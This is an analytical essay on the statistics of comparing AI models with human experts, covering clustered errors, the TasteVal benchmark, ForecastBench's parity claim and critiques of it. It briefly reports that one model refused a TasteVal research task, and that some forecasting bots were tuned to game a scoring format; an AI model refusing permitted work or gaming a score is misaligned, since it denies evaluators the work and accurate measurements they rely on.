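There are n/m groups. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average difference:

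(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first factor is the variance for independent questions. The second is the *design effect*, a standard quantity in survey sampling. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would carry the same information.

For 300 questions in 30 groups of 10, with r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 300 questions count as about 81 independent questions. Adding questions to the same groups soon makes little difference, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by r, which is 100 here.

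| Questions in each of 30 groups | Total questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 46 |
| 5 | 150 | 68 |
| 10 | 300 | 81 |
| 20 | 600 | 90 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 98 |

An analyst who treats the 300 questions as independent will use a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. If the AI and the expert are equally good, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate will then show a significant difference about 31% of the time.

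The correlation also reduces power. Detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power takes 314 independent questions if exactly one side is right on 40% of them. With 300 questions in these 30 groups, the power is about 30%, and even unlimited questions per group would raise it only to about 35%. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, describe the same limit for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, where 80% power may be impossible to achieve with few groups. In the research record, 80% power would take 1,162 questions from 117 groups of ten, or 409 questions from 205 groups of two.

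The right value of r depends on what the questions share. In education research, most correlations within groups lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. For right-or-wrong answers, we can estimate r from how much the AI's true lead varies between groups. If the lead has a standard deviation of 15 points across papers and exactly one side is right on 40% of questions, r is about 0.15²/0.4, or 0.06. Ten questions per paper then give a design effect of 1.5. For r to be 0.3, the standard deviation would have to be about 35 points, which seems high for questions that only come from the same paper but plausible for questions that depend on the same fact.

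Near-copies of a question reduce the effective sample size even more. Qiu used maths problems built from templates, changing only details such as names and numbers. For one small model, the correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. The score on a 100-problem test had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

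### Estimating the error from the record itself

A record-keeper doesn't need to know r to allow for it. *Clustered standard errors*, which Miller recommends whenever evaluation questions come in related groups, measure the correlation from the results. Subtract the overall average from each score difference, and add up what remains within each group to get a total S for that group. The standard error of the average difference is then

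(1/n) × √(ΣS²)

Suppose an AI and an expert answer 60 questions, ten from each of six papers. The AI's leads on the six papers are 7, 6, 4, −1, −3 and −1 questions, so overall it leads by 12 questions, or 20 percentage points. On 26 of the questions, only one of the two is right. McNemar's test gives a z of 12/√26, or 2.35, which looks significant.

Subtracting the average lead of two questions per paper leaves group totals of 5, 4, 2, −3, −5 and −3. Their squares sum to 88, so the standard error is √88/60, or 15.6 points. The 20-point lead is only 1.3 standard errors, well short of significance. The AI did much better than the expert on three papers and slightly worse on the other three, and six papers are too few to tell which result is typical.

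The correction can be large in real evaluations too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP was about three times the ordinary standard error, so its questions are as informative as roughly 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

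The *bootstrap* estimates the error by simulation. The analyst draws questions at random from the record, putting each one back, until the new set is as large as the original. They calculate the score difference for this set, repeat this a thousand times or more, and use the spread of the results to estimate the error. For correlated questions, they draw whole groups instead of single questions. A two-level bootstrap draws groups first, then questions or repeated runs within each group.

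Both methods fail with few groups because they estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the record. With only one group, the differences from the average sum to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero, and a bootstrap that draws whole groups draws the same group every time. With g groups, the estimated variance is about (g − 1)/g of the true variance on average, and it is also very imprecise when g is small.

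*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and reports that tests with 11 to 20 groups raise false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. Qiu measured how often 95% intervals from a group bootstrap contained the true score:

| Groups in the sample | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| 50 maths templates | 97% |
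| 20 maths templates | 93% |
| 10 maths templates | 85% |
| 8 code repositories | 91% |
| 4 code repositories | 82% |
| 2 code repositories | 53% |
| 1 code repository | 0% |

One remedy is to treat each group's average as a single observation and use a t-test, which allows for the small number of groups. In the six-paper example, the standard error rises to 17.1 points and the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.57 standard errors, so the interval runs from −24 to +64 points. Qiu tested another remedy, which is to estimate r from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought the coverage of the intervals for ordinary accuracy back to between 93% and 98%. For research forecasts, the earlier results could come from other models' answers to similar questions, though r may differ between models.

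Correcting for correlation between questions requires knowing which ones to group together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups questions by the similarity of their text, which helps when nobody has labelled the groups. But two research questions can depend on the same fact without sharing any wording. A question can also belong to several groups, for example when it shares a benchmark with some questions and a laboratory with others. A cautious record-keeper can calculate the clustered standard error for each grouping and report the largest.

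### TasteVal's eight tasks

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Each of its eight tasks is a fixed research problem in an area such as choosing training data, modelling human preferences or making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn invented the tasks and keep them secret so that models can't have seen solutions.

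The model or person under test acts as the Researcher, who describes experiments in words but never writes or runs the code. A separate AI agent, the Coder, carries out each experiment and reports what happened. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether the Researcher is a person or a model. One AI monitor rejects experiment descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports in which the Coder gives research advice. This arrangement separates research judgment from programming skill.

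Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI models. The Researcher sees how each submission scores on a validation set, and the final result comes from a hidden test set. Jaffe and Sherburn express skill as a *compute multiplier*. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When two attempts end at different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn count the weaker attempt's whole computing budget, but count the stronger attempt's computing time only until it first reached the weaker one's final score.

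The study recruited 24 experts, used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline, and ran 20 models six times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so this result comes from seven tasks and 42 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.7 and GPT-6 Astra had one of 1.6, but both intervals included 1, so neither model was clearly better than the baseline.

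### Why more runs would barely help

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated these intervals with a two-level bootstrap that drew tasks first and then runs within each task. They report that multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

The reported interval allows a rough calculation of what more data would do. Multipliers are ratios, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, on which the interval implies a standard error of about 0.34. With T tasks and k runs per task, the squared standard error is

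τ²/T + σ²/(Tk)

Here τ² is the variance of the true log multipliers between tasks, and σ² is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. If the two variances are equal and each task has six runs, the second term is only a seventh of the total.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 42 | 1.2 to 4.5 |
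| 7 | 24 | 168 | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| 7 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| 28 | 1 | 28 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| 28 | 6 | 168 | 1.6 to 3.2 |

Running the model four times as often on the same tasks barely changes the interval, while using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error. Running 28 tasks once each would be more informative than the actual design and would take a third fewer runs. If runs vary less than tasks do, as Jaffe and Sherburn's remark suggests, extra runs would help even less.

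Repeated answers from a model to one question also provide less information than the same number of independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by a language model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Evaluators still have a reason to add runs rather than tasks, because tasks cost far more. A run of Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt cost $9,123. Each task also took about 30 hours to design and build. With three experts per task, going from 7 tasks to 28 would cost about $575,000 in expert attempts and take 630 hours of design. The 126 extra model runs would cost about $36,000.

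With only seven tasks, the bootstrap interval is also too narrow. Replacing the usual 1.96 standard errors with the t-test's 2.45 gives an interval from about 1.0 to 5.3, so the advantage over the expert baseline is borderline significant. The bootstrap also holds the experts' results fixed, which leaves out any luck in their attempts. Opus 5.5 is probably more efficient than the baseline on tasks like these, but the evidence is weaker than the published interval suggests.

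The benchmark gives better evidence about how models compare with one another. A task that happens to suit AI raises the multipliers of many models at once, and this shared effect partly cancels when we compare two of them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore trust the trend more than any single multiplier. They estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

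### Four safety papers with hidden experiments

In a smaller test in 2026, researchers checked whether language models could guess the experiments in AI safety papers. They showed each model the main finding of each of four papers and hid the follow-up experiments. The model then proposed up to 64 experiments, and another model judged which of the hidden ones the proposals matched. The researchers tested seven models and repeated each combination of model, paper and number of proposals four times.

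The share of hidden experiments found varied more between papers (standard deviation 0.158) than between models (0.112). With 64 proposals each, the models together found all eight hidden experiments in the easiest paper but only two of seven in the hardest.

That alone would not prevent a fair comparison, because every model was tested on the same papers. But the gaps between models also depended on the paper. GPT-5.5 found 23 percentage points more of the hidden experiments than Claude Fable 5 on each of two papers and 6 points more on the third, but 4 points fewer on the fourth. Its average lead is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +33 points when each paper counts as one observation. Repeating each test 40 times instead of four would still leave only four observations.

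Five of the seven hidden experiments in the hardest paper concerned inoculation prompting, which trains a model on bad examples together with an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to behave that way without the instruction. No model made the connection to inoculation prompting, so every model missed all five. Counting them as five independent failures would exaggerate the evidence, since one missing idea explains them all.

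The test also gave no credit for proposing a good experiment that the authors hadn't run, so a low score could mean a model's research choices were different rather than worse.

### How many comparisons 11,488 pairs contain

The largest set of research comparisons discussed so far, which Mule and colleagues built from public leaderboards, has 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards, an average of 16 each. When groups differ in size, the m in the design effect becomes Σm²/n, the size of the group that an average question belongs to, which gives large groups more weight. One leaderboard for code generation supplies 864 pairs, and the 20 largest supply 45% of the total, so m is at least 170. Even if r were only 0.05, the design effect would be at least 9.5, and the 11,488 pairs would count as about 1,200 independent pairs or fewer.

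Pairs from the same leaderboard also reuse the same ideas. Mule and colleagues started from every possible pair of ideas within a leaderboard and period, then kept those whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations. Since k ideas form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, 43 ideas would be enough to produce 864 pairs. The true number of ideas must be larger because of the filter, but it could still be far below 864. If one idea did unexpectedly well because its authors tuned it carefully, that affects every pair that includes the idea.

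Most of the pairs were for training, so the question matters most for the 869 test pairs. These use at most 693 ideas, so each idea appears in at least 2.5 pairs on average. If every idea appeared exactly that often, each pair would share an idea with about three others. With a correlation of 0.2 between pairs that share an idea, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6, and the 869 pairs would count as about 540. The calculation should also account for shared leaderboards, since pairs without a common idea may still share a benchmark.

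The paper's main result, a 16-point gap between its small trained model and GPT-5 on the test pairs, easily remains significant after allowing for correlation between the pairs. An effective sample size of at least 90 pairs would be enough, even if the two models disagreed as often as their scores allow.

The results outside language processing are less secure. The second test set has 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards, or about 15 per leaderboard. If r is 0.1, the design effect is at least 2.4, and the pairs are equivalent to at most 290 independent ones. A small model's lead of 22 pairs over GPT-5 would then be significant only if exactly one model was right on fewer than about 52 pairs, rather than the 125 calculated earlier for independent pairs. Mule and colleagues also report results for the 52 pairs whose papers all date from 2025 or later. The small model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25,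 but a lead of five can't be significant even if the pairs are independent.

### From five fields to a sixth

The same reasoning applies to whole fields of research. Suppose a record has 2,000 questions from each of five fields, and the AI leads the experts by 12, 9, 7, 3 and −1 points, an average of 6. If we treat all 10,000 questions as independent, and exactly one side is right on 40% of them, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from about 5 to 7 points.

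That interval describes the average lead in these five fields. Someone who wants to use the AI in a sixth field needs to know how much the lead varies between fields, and the record has only five observations of that. The standard deviation of the five leads is s = 5.1 points. If the new field resembles a random draw from the same population, the interval for the AI's lead there is

6 ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

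which runs from about −10 to +22 points. More questions in the same five fields wouldn't narrow it much. Adding fields would help, but only up to a point, because the lead in a new field would still vary by about 5 points around the average.

Results from Mule and colleagues show that an advantage in one field can disappear in others. The trained model led GPT-5 by 16 points on language processing but trailed it by 0.3 points on the other fields. The test set for those fields differed in other ways, such as including pairs with very close results, so the change of field may not explain the whole drop.

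### Questions that never resolve

Conceptual alignment work raises a harder problem because many of its questions may never resolve. Examples include whether a definition of deception captures what matters and whether an argument that a future AI system will be safe is sound. A track record contains no observations of how well an AI answers such questions. The other five fields are in the record because their questions could resolve, so conceptual work can't be treated as a sixth field drawn at random. Statistics therefore can't supply a confidence interval for the AI's performance on conceptual work. Anyone who relies on the record for this work must argue that the AI applies the same judgment to conceptual questions as to those that resolved.

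Judgment may carry over to conceptual work because much of it seems general. Predicting experiments well requires weighing conflicting evidence, noticing when a result has another explanation and avoiding overconfidence, all of which matter in conceptual work too. TasteVal gives some support for a general ability, since models' compute multipliers closely follow their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models are better at almost everything, and any two abilities that improved over the same years would show such a relationship.

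For a more direct test, Jaffe and Sherburn removed some of the feedback from versions of four tasks. They hid the scoring method and the validation scores, so the Researcher had to find its own way to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Opus 5.0 stayed far ahead, which suggests that rankings between models may carry over to work with less feedback.

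However, both multipliers fell by half or more, which suggests that results with clear feedback overstate how well models do without it. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts who provided the human baseline had seen the scores and might also have done worse without them, so the test can't show whether removing the scores would hurt the AI more than people.

The main argument against carry-over is that developers can train an AI on questions with answers, so it may become excellent at those while improving little at questions that nobody can grade. As described in the first section, Ryan Greenblatt prefers to test AIs without first training them on forecasting. This addresses the worry but is hard to do in practice, since training on tasks with checkable answers may teach many of the same skills.

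The missing skills may also be the ones that conceptual work needs most. Jaffe and Sherburn read some of the attempts and found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A clear score limits the damage from such habits, because a lack of progress eventually reveals a mistaken conclusion. Conceptual work has no such score, so a mistake could go unnoticed for years. TasteVal also gives the Researcher a problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose problems worth working on.

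The case against relying on an AI for conceptual work seems stronger if its developers trained it heavily on resolved questions than if it does well without such training. A laboratory could learn more by ordering its resolved questions by how much feedback the forecaster gets, from experiments with an immediate score to projects whose value becomes clear only after years. If the AI's lead over experts stays the same across that range, relying on it for conceptual work is more reasonable. If the lead shrinks as feedback becomes scarcer, the laboratory should expect little or no advantage on work that provides no feedback.

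## The human baseline

An AI's lead over experts depends on the experts as much as on the AI. The human score it is compared with, called the human baseline, can be one expert's score, the average score of several experts, the score of a panel's joint answer, or the best expert's score. The same AI can beat one of these baselines and lose to another.

### One AI against several human scores

Suppose five experts have true accuracies of 52%, 56%, 60%, 64% and 68% on questions with two possible answers, and an AI has a true accuracy of 65%. All six answer the same 45 questions, and their mistakes are unrelated.

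| Human baseline | Expected accuracy | AI's expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| One expert picked at random | 52% to 68% | −3 to +13 points |
| Average of the five | 60% | +5 points |
| Majority vote of the five | 68% | −3 points |
| Best expert, known in advance | 68% | −3 points |
| Whoever scores highest on these 45 questions | about 71% | −6 points |

The majority is right more often than the average expert because it is wrong only when at least three experts are wrong on the same question. This advantage shrinks if the experts tend to make the same mistakes, and it disappears if they are all guessing.

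Panels also help with probabilities. Let e be the experts' typical error and ρ the correlation between two experts' errors. The average of k forecasts then has a mean squared error of

e² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With e = 0.20 and ρ = 0.5, one expert's errors add 0.040 to the expected Brier score, while the errors in the mean forecast of a panel of five add 0.024. Averaging therefore lowers the expected score by 0.016 without any expert knowing more. Taking the median has much the same effect.

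The gap between people and bots can depend on whether they are compared as individuals or as teams. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters (Pros) with AI bots on 99 questions. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. But when Metaculus combined the Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, the Pros' lead was not statistically significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the following season, when four Pros beat every bot and the two teams were almost level. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots did far worse against the Pros than the top ten did.

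The right baseline is whatever the AI would replace. A laboratory that now asks one senior researcher should compare the AI with individual researchers, and one that uses a committee should compare it with the committee.

### Picking the best expert

In the last row of the table, the winner's score is higher than anyone's true accuracy because the top scorer has usually also been lucky. The same problem affects Wen and colleagues' figure of 60% for the best experts. If all five experts on a topic had tossed coins for its nine or so pairs, the best would have scored 69% on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any expert could predict which idea would work.

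TasteVal has a milder version of the problem, since its baseline is the best of about three human attempts per task. If the efficiency of attempts typically varies by a factor of two, the best of three is about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical attempt, and the best of ten about 2.9 times. Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 would then have been about 1.4 if Jaffe and Sherburn had recruited ten experts per task. Using the best attempt sets a demanding baseline, but it makes multipliers from studies with different numbers of experts impossible to compare directly.

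The remedy is to choose the best experts on one set of questions and score them on another. Metaculus picked its team of bots this way, using only questions that the Pros had not answered. *Superforecasters*, the elite forecasters in many comparisons with AI, also earned the title on earlier questions. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), researchers identified them by their rank at the end of a season that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions.

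Luck still affects which experts are chosen, but that luck no longer counts towards their score. If experts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points, and luck over 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, then skill accounts for 36/(36 + 24), or 60%, of the variance in their scores. An expert who scored 10 points above average can be expected to score 6 points above average on new questions.

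In most of the research comparisons described so far, the experts qualified through publications or years of experience. Those credentials may be weak evidence of how well someone predicts results, so a group selected on that basis may not include the strongest human forecasters of research.

### The error that more questions can't remove

A second panel of five experts would have a different average accuracy from the first, however many questions both answered. Let ω be the standard deviation of true accuracy among experts. The average of k experts drawn at random then has a variance of ω²/k from the choice of people. If V is the variance of the difference between the AI's score and the panel's average score on a single question, the standard error of the AI's lead over n questions is

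√(ω²/k + V/n)

Adding questions shrinks only the second term. If ω is 6 points, the standard error with five experts is at least 6/√5, or 2.7 points, however many questions they answer. The table uses V = 0.25.

| Questions | 5 experts | 20 experts | 50 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 5.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 400 | 3.7 points | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,600 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
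| Unlimited | 2.7 points | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |

A study can reliably detect a lead only if it is at least 2.80 standard errors, which is about 7.5 points with five experts. Detecting a 5-point lead requires 12 experts, and a 3-point lead requires 32, even with unlimited questions.

The record-keeper can estimate ω from the experts' scores by subtracting the variance due to luck. If experts' scores on 100 questions have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, the variance is about 60. Luck accounts for 24 of that, which leaves 36, and the square root gives an ω of 6 points.

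Using more experts doesn't have to mean collecting more answers. If five experts each answer 200 questions, or 50 experts each answer a random 20 of the same 200, the total is 1,000 answers, with five per question. The second design reduces the error due to the choice of experts from 2.7 points to 0.8. But 20 answers reveal little about any one expert, so this design can't identify the best ones.

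This error matters for claims about experts in general, but someone who only wants to know whether the AI beats the five people on their own staff can leave it out.

### Time, pay and tools

Human scores also depend on how much time people have. Wen and colleagues' experts spent nine minutes on each pair, and Metaculus gave its Pros three days per question. Giving people and models equal time wouldn't necessarily be fair. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take the writer a week. A sensible rule is to give experts the time they would spend on a real decision. Scoring their answers at two time limits would also show whether they were still improving when they stopped.

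Pay affects how hard people try. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, in which AIs came first, second and fifth. The human participants shared a $5,000 prize in proportion to their points. MacKay recommends this kind of reward, but it gave most participants little reason to spend days on a question.

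Differences in tools can be easy to miss. On some Metaculus questions, the forecast is a probability distribution, which people draw on a screen and bots submit through software. Some bot makers put narrow spikes on the whole numbers, which raised their bots' scores without improving the forecasts. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers this.

The hardest condition to settle is whether the experts may use AI. Top human forecasters already do, according to Telling the Future. A ban makes the comparison cleaner, but it is hard to enforce over several days and makes researchers work in a way they are giving up. A laboratory considering whether to remove people from a decision needs to know how the AI compares with researchers who use AI. These researchers will often give the AI's answer, so the gap between them and the AI will be smaller, and so will its variance.

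### Thirty-nine superforecasters in July 2024

The best documented comparison of AI with elite human forecasters comes from ForecastBench and concerns general events, not research. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, releases new questions about the future every two weeks, so nobody can know the answers in advance. Half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One example is whether hostilities between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. The rest are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia.

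For the human baseline in *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 39 superforecasters nine days and randomly assigned each of them 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and answer further questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the median forecast became the human score.

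The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. On the same questions, the median forecast of 500 members of the public, who had an hour for 20 questions, scored 0.121, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The superforecasters' lead over the model was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

### Comparing forecasters who share no questions

Later models answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes this method.

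For dataset questions, the method treats each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster, a part due to the question, and noise, and estimates all the parts together from everyone's scores. The superforecasters shared questions with the models of 2024, those models shared questions with later ones, and so on, which lets the method compare forecasters who had no questions in common. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues describe that comparison as fully extrapolated through the models in between.

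For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so the adjusted score measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173 (lower is better).

This method assumes that market prices are as accurate in 2026 as they were in 2024. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since then, beating the market has become harder and the method underrates recent systems.

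Luck adds some error to each link of the chain, and giving the AI new questions can't reduce the error in the human link. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of ForecastBench's published data and code, gives a 95% interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters' adjusted market score, which implies a standard error of about 0.0086. So even if an AI had answered unlimited market questions, its score would have to differ from the superforecasters' by about 0.024 for a test to detect the difference reliably.

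### The July 2026 statement

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. On a linear trend, models would match superforecasters in November 2026. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post objected to comparing one model with the median of a crowd. The objection has some merit. With the errors assumed above, going from one forecaster to eight improves the expected Brier score by 0.0175, nearly all of the 0.020 gap, so a single superforecaster might have been no better than GPT-4.5.

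*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.017 by March 2026, and introduces the *Brier Index*, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper but later withdrew that claim. With a single question, the index depends on the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration.

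The Forecasting Research Institute announced parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, writes its own search queries, gathers recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The Institute called all of them statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

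The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that its extrapolation from them becomes less reliable over time. It also says the results may shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, and the Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### Why no difference isn't equality

A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equal, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equal. The observed gap is only about 0.23 standard errors, but whether that is good evidence of parity depends on the size of the standard error, which the p-value alone doesn't give. Even if a system were truly two standard errors worse than the superforecasters, a one-sided 5% test would miss the difference 36% of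 the time.

An *equivalence test* applies the margin of a "not worse" claim in both directions. It uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the AI is worse by the margin m or more, and one to rule out that it is better by m or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m, and the tester can call the AI and the human baseline equivalent.

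If the two sides really are equal, an equivalence test has 80% power when the margin is 2.93 standard errors, so

n ≈ 8.56 × Var(d) / m²

If the AI and the human baseline give different answers on 40% of two-way questions, it takes about 1,370 questions to show that their accuracy is equivalent to within 5 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, it takes about 343.

Metaculus's two 2026 seasons show how misleading a high p-value can be. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. For example, the score is −5 if the bots gave the outcome 57% and the Pros gave it 60%. The last column gives 90% intervals calculated from the published results.

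| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | Two-sided p-value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 0.49 | −4.3 to 1.8 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 | about −5.6 to 5.0 |

The summer gap is smaller and its p-value is much higher, but the summer results were noisier. With a margin of 5, only the spring record would have shown equivalence. Both records are better evidence on parity than ForecastBench, because the bots and the Pros forecast the same questions at about the same time.

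Dominus's figures allow a rough equivalence test for ForecastBench's market questions. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, so Cassi was ahead by 0.0047. Cassi and the superforecasters answered separate questions, so their errors combine to give the difference a standard error of about 0.0124. The 90% interval for Cassi's Brier score minus the superforecasters' therefore runs from about −0.025 to 0.016.

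With a margin of 0.01, Cassi fails both tests. With a margin of 0.02, it passes as "not worse", but that margin seems too generous, because in March Kučinskas and colleagues called a smaller overall gap of 0.017 substantial and equated it with a little over a year of progress in language models. The market data are compatible with parity, a large lead for Cassi, or a lead for the superforecasters nearly as large as the one in March.

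### Good Judgment's objections

A week after the announcement, Good Judgment published a reply, *Not So Fast*. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main objection is that the comparison sets AI systems that keep improving against human forecasts from July 2024. This is a fair objection to any claim about superforecasters today, who may have improved by using AI. The Institute had already conceded part of it in its caveats.

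Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Its own research found that teams do better. The company's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* said that they did not work in teams at all and faced severe time limits. Karger and colleagues' account of the group stage contradicts the claim that there was no teamwork. Still, a few days of shared comments are less than the structured teamwork that Good Judgment sells.

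The company notes that its projects typically use at least 16 superforecasters per question, compared with an average of eight in ForecastBench. The difference probably matters little, because under the earlier assumptions about panels, going from eight to 16 forecasters improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.001, far less than the uncertainty in the comparison.

Its criticism of the questions is stronger. Dataset questions suit software that can look up long data series. Developers have also had two years to study the format, which was new to the superforecasters. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about new situations with little data. Research decisions often involve such situations too, so parity on ForecastBench would be weak evidence of parity in research judgment.

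Another objection is that AI systems may just be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, and Bastani and colleagues themselves reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment points out that the July statement did not address whether the newer systems do the same.

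The company also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. But only about eight of these decisions are made each year, so the test is too small to show whether the AI matches the market or is somewhat better or worse.

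### What copying the price earns

In August 2026, Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeats the displayed price on every market question would get a Brier Index of 70.9 under ForecastBench's scoring rule. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. Always answering 50% scores 50, so copying the price would have gained most of the points that the superforecasters and Cassi scored above that baseline.

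| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone repeating the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Access to the price explains nearly all of the difference between the first two rows, and these models would have done even better by repeating the price unchanged. About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard score no higher than a forecaster that only copied the price would.

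Copying the displayed price doesn't explain Cassi's result, though. That price is ten days old when forecasts are due, so a system could look up a newer one, but even the price on the due date would score only 72.3. The superforecasters saw the displayed price too, and some referred to it in their written reasons. Cassi and the superforecasters both seem to have added something to the market's forecast. That conclusion is tentative because Dominus tested 527 entries at once, a problem the next section covers.

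The superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 questions, because the other 33 market questions in their set had not resolved by August. The overall score gives those 57 as a group the same weight as 521 dataset results, which come from only about 110 questions that ForecastBench asked for several dates each. If Cassi's scores vary from question to question as much as the superforecasters' do, reliably detecting a true gap of 0.005 between them would take about 2,700 market questions for each.

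Dominus also checked whether the 57 questions favoured the humans. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market's forecast is uncertain, so a set with many such questions would overstate their skill. The effect is real, but correcting for it improves the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

Published index values from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, which could look like worse forecasting, but their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. ForecastBench calculates the index by adding the average difficulty of all its market questions back to the adjusted score, and that average had risen by more than a third.

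The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have answered Good Judgment point by point. It did tell Dominus that it scores these systems against the price on the due date because they have tools and can be expected to find current information. In its July statement, it promised a new superforecaster round and new dataset questions for autumn 2026.

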